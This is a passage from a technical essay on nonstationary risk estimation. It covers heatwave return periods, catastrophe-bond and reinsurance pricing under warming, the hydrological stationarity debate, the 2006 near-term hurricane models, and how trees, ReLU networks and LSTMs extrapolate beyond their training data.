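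There is better evidence that the fit was at fault. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, 2023) tested the standard method on simulated climates, and *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023) describes the test. Zeder and colleagues pooled 84 runs of one climate model and 90 of another to get a reliable 100-year temperature for each. They then fitted a GEV with a trend to 71-year stretches of single runs, about as much data as Philip and colleagues had. These short fits tended to make the 100-year temperature too low and its return period too long. The bias disappeared with larger samples, and climate change made it worse. Zeder and colleagues trace it to maximum likelihood, a common fitting method that tends to make the GEV's shape parameter too negative when the record is short. Bayesian fitting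 removed part of the bias. Including the extreme event, as Philip and colleagues did in their preferred fit, introduces another bias.

If 71 years of measurements at one place are too few, measurements from nearby places may help. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2024) tested this in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, using 7,992 weather stations. They withheld more than 1,500 exceptionally hot annual maxima, fitted four models to the rest and checked whether each model's upper limit was above the withheld temperatures. With a separate trend fitted at each station, the limit was very likely (at least 90 per cent probability) high enough for only 16.2 per cent of the events. Adding drought, El Niño and other climate patterns to the single-station fits lowered the share to 11.8 per cent, because the extra parameters added noise. Using data from neighbouring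 stations to estimate each station's parameters raised it to 93.9 per cent. The most complex model, which also allowed for the same heatwave striking several stations at once, reached 85.7 per cent.

The temperature near Nanaimo, British Columbia, reached 38.0 °C in 2021. The simplest model gave a 10 per cent probability that the upper limit on temperature there was at least that high, while both spatial models gave a probability of practically 100 per cent. Neither spatial model was fitted to the 2021 value, so the earlier measurements were compatible with such heat once the analysis used more than one station.

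A limit set far too high would pass this test too. Risser and colleagues also scored the probability that each model gave to the withheld temperatures. The spatial models did better, but a score based only on extreme events favours models that overpredict them. In the ordinary years, both spatial models fit worse than the simplest one by a standard measure. The results show that single-station limits are often too low, but they don't show that the spatial limits are right.

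A separate analysis of Portland, *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* (2022), estimates the return period there at 300 to 1,000 years. It uses a heavy-tailed distribution, arguing that the maritime climate makes very hot days more likely than a symmetric distribution implies. Its range includes the 700 years that Philip and colleagues estimated for Portland in the present climate. The paper presents its result as contradicting earlier claims that the heatwave was "virtually impossible", but Philip and colleagues used that phrase for a climate without human-caused warming.

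A 1,000-year event is also more likely to happen somewhere in the world than its name suggests. If the world had 100 independent regions of this kind, one of them would have such an event every ten years on average, and researchers would then study that region. This selection and the bias in short records are enough to explain the heatwave without assuming it was a new kind of event, although feedbacks may still have contributed.

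Uncertainty about the upper tail also makes the effect of climate change harder to estimate. Philip and colleagues combined observations with climate models and concluded that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. In the most complex model of Risser and colleagues, the 2021 temperature in Nanaimo is only about six times as likely with 2022 greenhouse gas levels as with 1901 levels. The two estimates use different areas and baselines, but they also depend on the fitted upper limit on temperature. That limit is lower in a cooler climate, and as it approaches the observed temperature, the ratio of probabilities goes to infinity. Projections are just as sensitive. In a world 2 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, Philip and colleagues estimate that such heat would most likely return every 5 to 10 years, but the low end of their estimate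 implies a return period of more than 300 years.

Most of these analyses allow the location to change but hold the shape constant. In most of the climate models examined in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, the shape drifts and turns negative after 2010, which gives the distribution an upper limit it did not have before. The shape does not drift in ERA5, the reanalysis used for comparison. If the models are right, a constant shape would overstate the most extreme heat in Europe, the opposite of the error in the Pacific Northwest. A growing scale offsets part of the effect.

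### What the error does to prices

*Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* turns a changing event rate into prices. Its annual rate is

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 e^{\beta X_t},$$

where $X_t$ is a temperature index that fluctuates around the fitted warming trend. The sensitivity $\beta$ is 0.6, so one degree of warming raises the rate by 82 per cent. This value is an assumption, because catastrophe databases have also become more complete over time and a regression on temperature would confuse the two trends. The sizes of individual losses do not depend on temperature in the main results. The stationary comparison keeps the rate at its starting value.

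The model prices two contracts. Excess-of-loss reinsurance pays the part of an insurer's losses above a threshold, up to a limit. A catastrophe bond pays investors a higher yield than a safe bond, and the extra yield is called the spread. In the simple version used here, investors lose everything they invested if losses reach a trigger. The results below are for one year, on a scale where the bond repays 100.

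| | Rate follows temperature | Stationary rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | 78.45 | 72.10 | +8.8% |
| Reinsurance premium | 19.15 | 17.25 | +11% |
| Bond price | 92.45 | 94.10 | −1.8% |
| Bond spread (percentage points) | 8.10 | 6.25 | +30% |
| Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years | 625.4 | 550.2 | +13.7% |

The last row matters for capital because the European Union's solvency rules require insurers to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years. The effect is larger if the size of losses also grows with temperature.

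The warming trend can explain little of the 8.8 per cent difference in average losses over one year. It raises the event rate by only 0.5 per cent over that year, and random temperature fluctuations add less than 0.4 per cent. Most of the gap must have another source, such as a simulation that starts below the trend line and catches up with it. In that case, the gap would mostly reflect an error in the starting level rather than the effect of leaving out the trend.

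The paper warns that if the stationary benchmark does not start at the same event rate as the climate model, the comparison mixes a wrong level with a missing trend and may overstate the effect of climate change. A benchmark that ignores temperature altogether gives a spread 2.80 percentage points too low. Holding temperature at its starting value reduces the gap to 1.85 points, and removing only the trend reduces it to 0.95. Even 0.95 points is much more than growth of 0.5 per cent a year could produce.

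For a one-year contract, the starting event rate matters far more than the trend. With the same warming and sensitivity, an insurer that uses the average rate since 1900 starts with a rate that is 25 per cent too low, while the trend during the contract adds half a per cent. Adjusting the event rates to the present climate would therefore remove nearly all of the error, if the insurer knew the right adjustment.

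The trend has more time to affect losses in longer contracts, and the reported gap in bond prices grows from 1.8 per cent at one year to 4.6 per cent at five years and 12.5 per cent at twenty. But the twenty-year prices, 79.80 with warming and 91.20 without, are hard to reconcile with the contract. The formula compares all losses up to maturity with a trigger of 100, and losses averaging 72 a year would total more than 1,400 over 20 years. Unless the trigger grows with the term, almost every bond would default and the price should be close to zero. The paper calls its results illustrative, and they are best read as showing only the direction of the error.

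### What it does to insurers' finances

A wrong event rate can also weaken an insurer gradually by causing it to build up too little capital. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* simulates the claims, premiums, reinsurance and investments of the Australian general insurance market together over several decades. It links floods, bushfires, cyclones and other hazards to weather variables, projects these under four emissions scenarios, and compares the results with those from a stationary version of the same model.

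Average underwriting losses are broadly similar in all versions, because the simulated insurers reprice every year and know how the risk has changed. Real premiums can lag behind the risk because of competition and regulation, so the simulation leaves out much of the harm that an outdated model could do. In bad years, however, the stationary version has smaller extreme losses and, when the market becomes insolvent, a smaller shortfall.

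It also underestimates the probability of insolvency in a scenario with high emissions and slow economic growth, where weak investment returns leave insurers with less capital to absorb rising claims. The scenario with the highest emissions has the fewest insolvencies because it assumes rapid economic growth, and insurers accumulate capital early. But when insurers do become insolvent late in that simulation, the share of claims left unpaid is larger than in any other scenario. The growth assumption doesn't account for the damage severe climate change could do to the economy, so the low insolvency rate may be too optimistic.

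The comparison has a benchmark problem like the bond study's. The stationary version omits the changes in hazards, the scenarios' economic growth paths and the uncertainty of the climate projections, so its lower insolvency rate reflects the combined effect of all three omissions. An insurer could correct every event rate in its catastrophe model and still underestimate its risk of insolvency if it assumed that investment returns would not change.

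## Does modelling the trend predict better than ignoring it?

Correcting an outdated event rate helps only if the correction is accurate. A trend fitted to one site's record is often inaccurate because most records are too short to separate a slow change from ordinary variation. In a test on 1,250 US river records, a model that ignored trends generally predicted later floods better than one that projected them forward. Fitting a trend did help where the catchment had physically changed, as long as the modeller didn't extend the trend beyond the end of the data.

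### The argument over stationarity

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that water planners could no longer assume that rivers vary within a fixed range. They objected that planners still used this assumption for projects meant to last decades, at a time when the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

The hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis objects that change is not the same as nonstationarity, because a random process is nonstationary only if its statistical properties follow a known function of time. In *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, he simulates a series whose average jumps to a new random level about every 50 steps. The first 100 values seem to contain one permanent shift, from about 1.8 to 3.5, but the process is stationary because all the levels are drawn from one fixed distribution. An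 analyst who treats the levels as known gets an unexplained variance of 0.04. Future levels are unknown, so the correct variance for predictions is 0.38, almost ten times as much. Mistaking a random swing for a predictable change therefore leads the analyst to underestimate future risk.

Koutsoyiannis thinks that many natural records behave like this, with slow swings on every timescale. He describes them with a long-memory process, in which the standard deviation of a $k$-year average is

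$$\sigma_k = \sigma\,k^{H-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single years. The Hurst coefficient $H$ is 0.5 if years are independent and approaches 1 as good and bad years cluster more strongly. For estimating the average, $n$ years of data are worth only $n^{2-2H}$ independent ones. With $H$ at 0.9, a century is worth 2.5 years. That value is not far-fetched, since 663 years of low-water levels on the Nile give 0.89.

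Koutsoyiannis's main example is the Boeoticos Kephisos, a river that supplies Athens. Its flow declined for most of the twentieth century, and from 1988 to 1994 it averaged 44 per cent of its earlier level. The driest decade on record would have a return period of 100,000 years if years were independent, but the return period is 270 years with long memory and an $H$ of 0.79. If the downward trend were extended instead, the river would be dry by 2050, and the standard deviation of annual flow would fall from 70 to 55 mm because the trend line accounts for some of the past variation. He calls both results absurd.

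He does accept nonstationary models where the cause is known and its future effect predictable, as with a dam or a growing city. He denies that climate change qualifies, because he considers climate models worthless for prediction. His objection is reasonable for floods on a single river, where even the direction of change is often unclear, but much less convincing for heat and sea level, which have risen as expected from physics.

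In *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, Matalas makes the milder case that nobody can be sure a trend will continue, however long it has lasted, and that water systems have enough spare capacity to cope with some change. Serinaldi and Kilsby worry more about fitting the wrong trend. In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), they reworked three published analyses of US rivers and added confidence intervals. When analysts infer the form of a trend from the data alone, uncertainty about that form can cancel any gain in accuracy. They recommend a stationary model with an allowance for persistence unless the analyst can identify a definite mechanism for the trend.

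Milly's group replied in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). They agreed that extra parameters make estimates less precise, and said they had never proposed finding trends from river records alone. They thought physical theory, climate models, measurements and expert opinion should all contribute. But they warned against treating an undetected trend as absent when there is good reason to expect one, since planners could then miss a real change until it had done damage. They also noted that some critics would keep stationarity and assume more uncertainty about the future, but a distribution that widens over time is itself nonstationary. They said nobody had yet found a replacement for the stationarity assumption.

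Both sides of the stationarity debate distrust a trend fitted to one record and extended for decades, and both would adjust for a cause they understood. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) recommend adapting past observations to represent future conditions and then using a stationary model. A catastrophe modeller who starts from climate-adjusted storms does much the same. The two sides disagree about whether climate science can supply a good enough adjustment.

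### When a fitted trend beats a constant

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, warn that using a nonstationary model unnecessarily may reduce predictive ability. For a straight-line trend, it is possible to calculate exactly when this happens. Suppose that the value in year $t$ is

$$y_t = a + bt + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $b$ is the true slope and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An analyst has $n$ years of data and wants the expected value in a year that lies $D$ years after the midpoint of the record.

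One option is to ignore the trend and use the average of the record. This estimate is wrong by $bD$ because the trend has moved on, and it also has the usual sampling error of an average. Its mean squared error is

$$b^2D^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The other option is to fit a line and extend it. That removes the bias, but any error in the slope grows with distance from the midpoint. The mean squared error becomes

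$$s^2D^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the fitted slope. It comes from dividing $\sigma^2$ by the sum of squared distances of the years from their midpoint, which is $n(n^2-1)/12$, and taking the square root.

Both expressions contain the term $\sigma^2/n$ and the factor $D^2$, so the fitted trend is better only if the true slope is larger than $s$. For 50 years of data, $s$ is about 1 per cent of $\sigma$ a year. How far ahead the analyst is predicting affects how much the choice of method matters, but not which method is better.

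In the rainfall example, the trend is 1.6 mm per decade and the Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of 25.7 mm, so the yearly change is 0.62 per cent of the standard deviation. With fewer than 68 years of data, ignoring this trend gives better predictions on average than fitting it, even though the trend is real. With 125 years, the slope is two and a half times its standard error and well worth including.

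The threshold is lower than the one in a significance test, which usually requires an estimated slope of about two standard errors. A trend with a true slope of one standard error would pass such a test only 17 per cent of the time. Dropping every trend that fails the test therefore discards some that would have improved the forecast, which supports Milly's warning. But with long memory, a trend must be steeper before modelling it improves the forecast, because its slope is harder to estimate. With $H$ at 0.79, as in the Athens river, the standard error of a slope fitted to 50 years nearly doubles, to 1.8 per cent of the noise a year.

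There is also no need to choose between all of the trend and none of it. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, multiply the predicted change by a factor between 0 and 1. If the true change is $d$ and the prediction of it has error variance $V$, the best factor is

$$k = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + V}.$$

When the change is as large as its standard error, $k$ is one half. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it adds some bias but reduces noise. The table shows its effect on the part of the squared error that depends on the trend, in units of $s^2D^2$.

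| True slope, in standard errors | Ignore the trend | Use all of it | Use half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.50 |

The best factor depends on the true change, which nobody knows, so analysts have to use the estimated change instead. A follow-up, *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator* (2009), tested this with simulated forecasts. The shrunken forecast was best when the true change was about as large as the error in its estimate. It was worse than ignoring the prediction when the change was very small, and worse than using the prediction in full when the change was large, but it never performed very badly.

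The method hardly changes climate models' temperature forecasts for the United Kingdom, because the predicted warming is large compared with its uncertainty. For winter rainfall, however, Jewson and Hawkins estimate that if the models' errors are strongly correlated, a forecast of no change is more accurate than the average of 14 models until about 2050. A trend from climate models therefore has the same trade-off as one fitted to measurements, but climate models can add information that the local record lacks.

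A shorter average is another compromise. If the slope is 1 per cent of $\sigma$ a year and there are 50 years of data, the 50-year average and the full trend line both typically miss next year's expected value by about 29 per cent of $\sigma$. The average of the last 27 years misses by 24 per cent, and a line with half the fitted slope by 23 per cent. But 27 years is the best window only for that slope, and it may not be possible to identify the best window from the data either. *Five year prediction of Sea Surface Temperature in the Tropical Atlantic* used back-testing, in which an analyst forecasts past years from the data before them. The best windows were 8 years for an average, 24 for a straight line and 17 for a line with a shrunken slope. The shrunken line was steeper than the full one because its window was shorter, and the tests did not identify the best window for a trend very precisely.

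### A test on 1,250 rivers

Adding parameters nearly always improves the fit to past data, so a fair comparison needs data that the modeller has held back. Luke and colleagues did this for floods in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (2017). They took 1,250 US records of each year's highest river flow and split every record in half. On the first half they fitted a log-Pearson Type III distribution, a three-parameter curve common in US flood studies, with and without trends in its parameters. They then compared three predictions for the second half:

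- the stationary fit, which ignores any trend
- the trend model with its trends extended through the second half
- the trend model frozen at the values it had reached by the end of the first half

The stationary fit did best overall, and the extended trend was rarely best. Where the catchment had physically changed during the first half, for example through human activity, the frozen model was strongly preferred to both alternatives. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such catchments.

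The straight-line calculation helps explain these results. For a year in the middle of the second half, freezing the trend amounts to using about half of it, as in the last column of the table. That beats ignoring the trend once the true slope exceeds 0.58 standard errors, and beats extending it until the slope reaches 1.73. The extended trend should therefore win only on rivers with a strong trend that carries on at the same pace. (A flood distribution with three parameters is more complicated than a straight line, so these thresholds are only a guide.)

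Physical changes to a catchment also tend to stop. A new dam, for example, causes a one-time drop in flood size. But a line fitted across the years before and after its construction slopes downwards, and extending that line would predict smaller floods every year even though nothing further had changed. Freezing the line at the end of the record keeps most of the adjustment without predicting further declines. Splitting the record where the change occurred also does this, and *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* reports that it improves estimates of moderate floods.

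The result probably doesn't carry over to every hazard. River floods have risen in some places and fallen in others, so a stationary model had a good chance of predicting better. Heat has a more consistent trend. The hottest day of the year has warmed by 0.19 °C per decade worldwide. At that rate, a trend fitted to 50 years of data should predict better than a constant wherever the year-to-year standard deviation is below about 1.9 °C.

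The difference between freezing a trend at its current level and extending it also depends on the time horizon. It can be large for an engineer designing a levee that has to last for decades. An insurer setting a price for the coming year extends the trend by only one year, so the two methods give almost the same answer. The insurer still has to choose between the long-term average and an estimate of the current level. The same caution applies to learned models, since training methods designed for distribution shift often fail to beat ordinary training on benchmarks.

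### The near-term hurricane models of 2006

Catastrophe modellers publicly made that choice after the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, which cost insurers more than $80 billion. In 2006 AIR, EQECAT and RMS each introduced a model of hurricane risk over the next five years, to replace or accompany the average since 1900. AIR based its model on a forecast of sea-surface temperature. RMS combined statistical analysis with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements, to reach a consensus on hurricane activity from 2006 to 2010.

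All three models raised expected losses considerably. Clark, who by then ran her own consultancy, reviewed them in the actuarial newsletter *Risk Management* (2009). RMS put average annual losses for the whole country 40 per cent above the long-term figure, and EQECAT put them 35 to 37 per cent above it. AIR also began at 40 per cent, but in 2007 it dropped the temperature forecast and lowered the increase to 16 per cent. RMS recommended its new rates for all standard uses, including by regulators and rating agencies.

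After three seasons, Clark compared the models with what had happened.

| Total for 2006–2008 | Atlantic hurricanes | US landfalls | US insured losses (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 17.7 | 5.1 | 30 |
| AIR | 22.0 | 6.4 | 37.2 |
| EQECAT | 24.1 | 6.9 | 40.8 |
| RMS | 25.2 | 7.2 | 42 |
| Actual | 19 | 4 | 13.3 |

The modellers had not published most of these numbers. Clark derived them by applying each company's percentage increase in losses to long-term averages, including an average loss of $10 billion a year. She acknowledged that this could overstate the number of storms, because part of the increase came from stronger hurricanes. The implied losses of $37 billion to $42 billion are a fairer basis for comparison and were about three times actual losses.

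The long-term average also did badly, at more than double the actual losses. It was closer mainly because it was lower, and a single storm could have reversed the ranking. According to Insurance Journal, another Katrina in the following two years would have brought losses up to the highest prediction. No such storm came, and by the end of 2010 Clark put the excess of predicted over actual losses at up to $53 billion.

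The modellers replied in PropertyCasualty360 in January 2011. RMS said its model gave probabilities, not a prediction of how many hurricanes would strike in a particular five years, and that the estimate should hold on average over many such periods. AIR said neither of its current models was a forecast of coming seasons. EQECAT said the result depended on the starting date, because losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, compared with roughly $12 billion to $13 billion in the models.

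EQECAT's comparison is not a fair test, because the disasters of 2004 and 2005 prompted the new models. RMS was right that a few quiet years do not refute a probability. But insurers had to set premiums and buy reinsurance using these rates, and a test over many five-year periods would take decades.

### How little five years can settle

Binter, Jewson and colleagues report in *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* that major hurricanes made landfall in the United States 0.65 times a year from 1900 to 2005, and 0.91 times a year from 1995 to 2005. The recent rate is 40 per cent higher, which happens to match the increase in losses that RMS announced.

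No major hurricane made landfall in the country from 2006 to 2010. If landfalls follow a Poisson process, the probability of that is

$$e^{-5 \times 0.65} = 3.9\% \quad\text{at the long-term rate, and}\quad e^{-5 \times 0.91} = 1.1\% \quad\text{at the recent one.}$$

The quiet spell was very unlikely at either rate, but it was between three and four times as likely at the lower one. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates should therefore have ended up nearly 80 per cent confident in the lower one. The count was zero, the lowest possible, so no other outcome could have favoured the lower rate more.

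A more ordinary five years would have been much less informative. Four or more major landfalls fit the higher, recent rate better, and three or fewer fit the lower, long-term rate. This rule would pick the wrong rate 41 per cent of the time if the long-term rate were correct, and 33 per cent of the time if the recent rate were correct. An analyst would need nearly 70 years of landfalls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the higher rate with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, but the Atlantic's previous warm phase lasted only about 40 years.

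A stronger argument against relying on recent landfalls came from Binter and colleagues, three of whom worked at RMS. They assumed that hurricane activity had jumped to a new level in 1995 and would stay there. That assumption favours recent data, but the average for 1995 to 2005 was still a worse estimate for major hurricanes than the average since 1900. Its typical error was 0.29 landfalls a year, against 0.27 for the longer average, because it was based on only ten major landfalls in eleven years. The recent average was better for hurricanes of all strengths, which are more numerous.

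Pooling the recent years with an earlier active period, 1943 to 1964, cut the error for major hurricanes to 0.17 and gave a rate of 0.85 a year. As in shrinkage, the slightly unsuitable data reduce noise more than they add bias. The improvement depends on the current active period continuing, but the calculation does not estimate the probability that it will end.

Modellers can get more data by counting hurricanes across the whole Atlantic instead of only those that reach land. But *Predicting landfalling hurricane numbers from basin hurricane numbers* finds that severe hurricanes had increased by 88 per cent in the Atlantic, compared with the long-term average, and by only 40 per cent at landfall. The Atlantic figure may be the better guide if the share of storms that reach land is constant, because it comes from more storms, but it overstates the risk to property if that share has fallen.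 The three seasons that Clark reviewed had slightly more Atlantic hurricanes than average but fewer landfalls. RMS said that it did not simply convert Atlantic counts into landfall counts.

### What became of the medium-term view

RMS withdrew its five-year model from review by the Florida Commission but kept offering it to clients as "medium-term rates". AIR kept its standard catalogue and a second one based on years with warm sea-surface temperatures. It acknowledged that the second was more uncertain because it used half as many years.

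*North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (Waters, 2021) describes the RMS approach 15 years later. Clients could choose between the average hurricane rate since 1900 and a forecast for 2021 to 2025, though some states still required insurers to use the historical rate in their price filings. The forecast combined 13 statistical models based on competing theories of why hurricane activity varies from decade to decade. RMS weighted each model by how well it reproduced parts of the historical landfall record. RMS also introduced a separate climate change model that runs to 2100 under different emissions scenarios.

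Weighting by past performance makes the method easier to check than a panel's judgement, but the weights still depend on the same few landfalls that were not enough to settle the argument in 2010. The forecast for 2021 to 2025 was higher than the previous one in every North Atlantic region, largely because RMS had added the 2019 and 2020 seasons.

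## Why do learned predictors fail when conditions move outside their training data?

Nobody chooses how a learned model extrapolates beyond its training data, whereas an analyst who extends a trend line can see where it leads. The model's predictions may repeat the last value, continue in a straight line or level off below a ceiling, depending on its mathematical form. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found that a neural network for Swiss rivers could not predict flows above 73 mm a day (flow divided by catchment area), although its training data included a flood of 183 mm a day.

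### What training leaves open

Training usually means choosing the parameters $\theta$ of a predictor $f_\theta$ to minimise the average error over $n$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction, for instance as a squared difference. Conditions with no examples add nothing to this sum. Two predictors that agree on every training example therefore get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

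Rare conditions make up very little of a model's training data. For example, a river's highest flow of the year occupies one day in 365. Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, name this scarcity of annual peaks as a drawback of learned flow models.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a low training error can vouch for predictions on different data. Their result covers classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a gust will take the roof off a house. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the share of wrong answers that a classifier $h$ gives on the training distribution $S$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its share on the new distribution $T$. Then

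$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

To find the distance $d(S,T)$, take two classifiers of the kind in use and compare how often they disagree under $S$ and under $T$. The distance is twice the largest gap that any such pair can produce. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that any single classifier of that kind achieves. (When the distance comes from a finite sample, the bound has a further term for sampling error.)

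The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher on the new data than on the training data, by the definition of the distance. On the training data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

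Suppose each classifier predicts that a roof fails above some threshold gust. No training gust exceeds 45 m/s, but 10 per cent of future gusts do. The rest follow the old distribution. A classifier with a threshold of 45 m/s and one with a threshold above the strongest future gust make the same prediction for every training gust and opposite predictions for every gust above 45 m/s. Half the distance is then 0.10, so the bound allows an extra ten percentage points of error. If all future gusts exceeded 45 m/s, the bound would allow an extra 100 points and so rule out no error rate.

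Under the bound, a model with low training error can fail when the distance is large, though it won't necessarily. Computing the bound also requires quantities that a catastrophe modeller may not have. Estimating the distance requires a sample of the new inputs, and nobody has measurements from a future climate. Estimating $\lambda$ requires the outcomes for those inputs as well. Ben-David and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be small in the cases that interest them, but concept shift can make it large, and then no classifier of the kind being trained does well on both distributions.

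Another weakness for insurance is that the bound gives every error the same weight, however large the loss. If one future gust in 200 exceeds 45 m/s, half the distance is only 0.005, but the model could be wrong about all of those gusts, and they could cause most of the losses.

### When a change in the inputs does harm

Covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, is harmless in one important case. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, shows that if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation, ordinary maximum likelihood remains the best method in large samples. The lecture notes by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short derivation. At each input $x$, the true parameters $\theta^*$ have an expected log-likelihood at least as high as any other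 parameters $\theta$:

$$E\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\big] - E\big[\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big] \ge 0 .$$

Since this is true at every input, it is also true of any average over inputs, so changing the mix of weather cannot make other parameters a better choice than the true ones.

A misspecified model cannot be right everywhere, so its best fit depends on where the training data lie. Suppose damage grows as the cube of the gust speed and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. With gusts spread evenly from 25 to 45 m/s, the line is 8 per cent too low at 45 m/s. With gusts spread evenly from 35 to 55 m/s, the fitted line is 64 per cent steeper and 5 per cent too high at 45 m/s, even though a gust of that speed does the same damage in both cases. Shimodaira proposed giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions.

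A large neural network can fit almost any curve, so misspecification seems a minor problem within the range of its data. But because the network is so flexible, many parameter settings fit the cubic curve between 25 and 45 m/s and give different predictions at 55 m/s. Shimodaira's result is reassuring only if the data constrain the parameters enough to determine the prediction at 55 m/s.

A moderate shift in conditions can reduce a learned model's accuracy only slightly. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained river models on records from 918 catchments in central Europe for 1960–1990 and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and retains information from earlier days. They scored it by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a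 perfect simulation and 0 for one no more accurate than always predicting the river's average flow.

The LSTM's median score dropped by 0.04 to 0.05 in the warmer period, compared with 0.03 or less for a hybrid of a neural network and conventional flow equations. The LSTM was still the most accurate model in both periods, but it exaggerated the effect of warming on high flows, which fell by 7.0 to 13.4 per cent in its simulations and by 3.6 to 9.7 per cent in the measurements.

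### How different models extrapolate

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average training outcome in each. Every gust above the last dividing line falls into the same box, so the prediction stays constant however strong the wind. Random forests and boosted trees average or add the predictions of many trees, so their predictions stay constant too.

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and idealised training, but they found the same behaviour in experiments with networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight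 line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions.

Such a network therefore fails on squares, square roots and cosines. It can learn a linear relation if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments where one input never varied, or took only negative values, the network got even linear relations wrong. A damage model trained in a county with one type of roof would have a similar gap in its training data.

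Networks with other units extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, extrapolated well on a tanh curve and badly on other functions. A network can also behave differently from its individual units. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens on one side and keeps growing on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output grew on both sides.

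The cubic damage curve shows how much the form matters. The table sets damage at 45 m/s, where training stops, to 1.

| Behaviour beyond 45 m/s | Damage at 55 m/s | Error | Damage at 65 m/s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cubic curve | 1.83 | none | 3.01 | none |
| Constant | 1.00 | 45% too low | 1.00 | 67% too low |
| Straight line fitted to 25–45 m/s | 1.33 | 27% too low | 1.74 | 42% too low |
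| Tangent at 45 m/s | 1.67 | 9% too low | 2.33 | 23% too low |
| Exponential with the same level and slope at 45 m/s | 1.95 | 7% too high | 3.79 | 26% too high |

The constant, the tangent and the exponential all match the true damage exactly at 45 m/s, so a check at that speed could not distinguish them. An actual decision tree would be somewhat less accurate than the constant in the table, because its last box also averages in damage from weaker gusts.

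Suppose the 40-billion-dollar event in the earlier four-event catalogue had gusts of 55 m/s throughout. A constant extrapolation would put its loss at about 22 billion dollars. The estimated average annual loss would drop by only 11 per cent, while the estimated 200-year loss would drop by 45 per cent.

None of these forms is always wrong. A house cannot lose more than its full value, so damage must level off at some speed, and far enough beyond that speed a constant would predict damage more accurately than a tangent.

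### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

River flow has no such natural limit within the range that matters for floods, but an LSTM imposes one. Each of its memory units holds a number $c_t$, the cell state, which it updates every day:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t , \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t) .$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the day's weather and the previous outputs. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much comes out. All three gates lie between 0 and 1. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the outputs $h_t$ of all the units,

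$$\hat{q}_t = b + \sum_j w_j\,h_{t,j} .$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, so does every $h_{t,j}$, and the prediction cannot exceed $b + \sum_j |w_j|$. Training determines this limit by setting the weights.

Baste and colleagues trained five such networks, with 64 units each, on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. The networks had a median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84 on later years, which is very good by the usual standard. The highest flow they could predict averaged 73 mm a day. Flows had exceeded that level on 66 days in the training data, about 0.01 per cent of the total, so the networks could not reproduce some of the floods they had been trained on. Squared-error training may be part of the cause, since fitting a few extreme days does little to reduce the average error.

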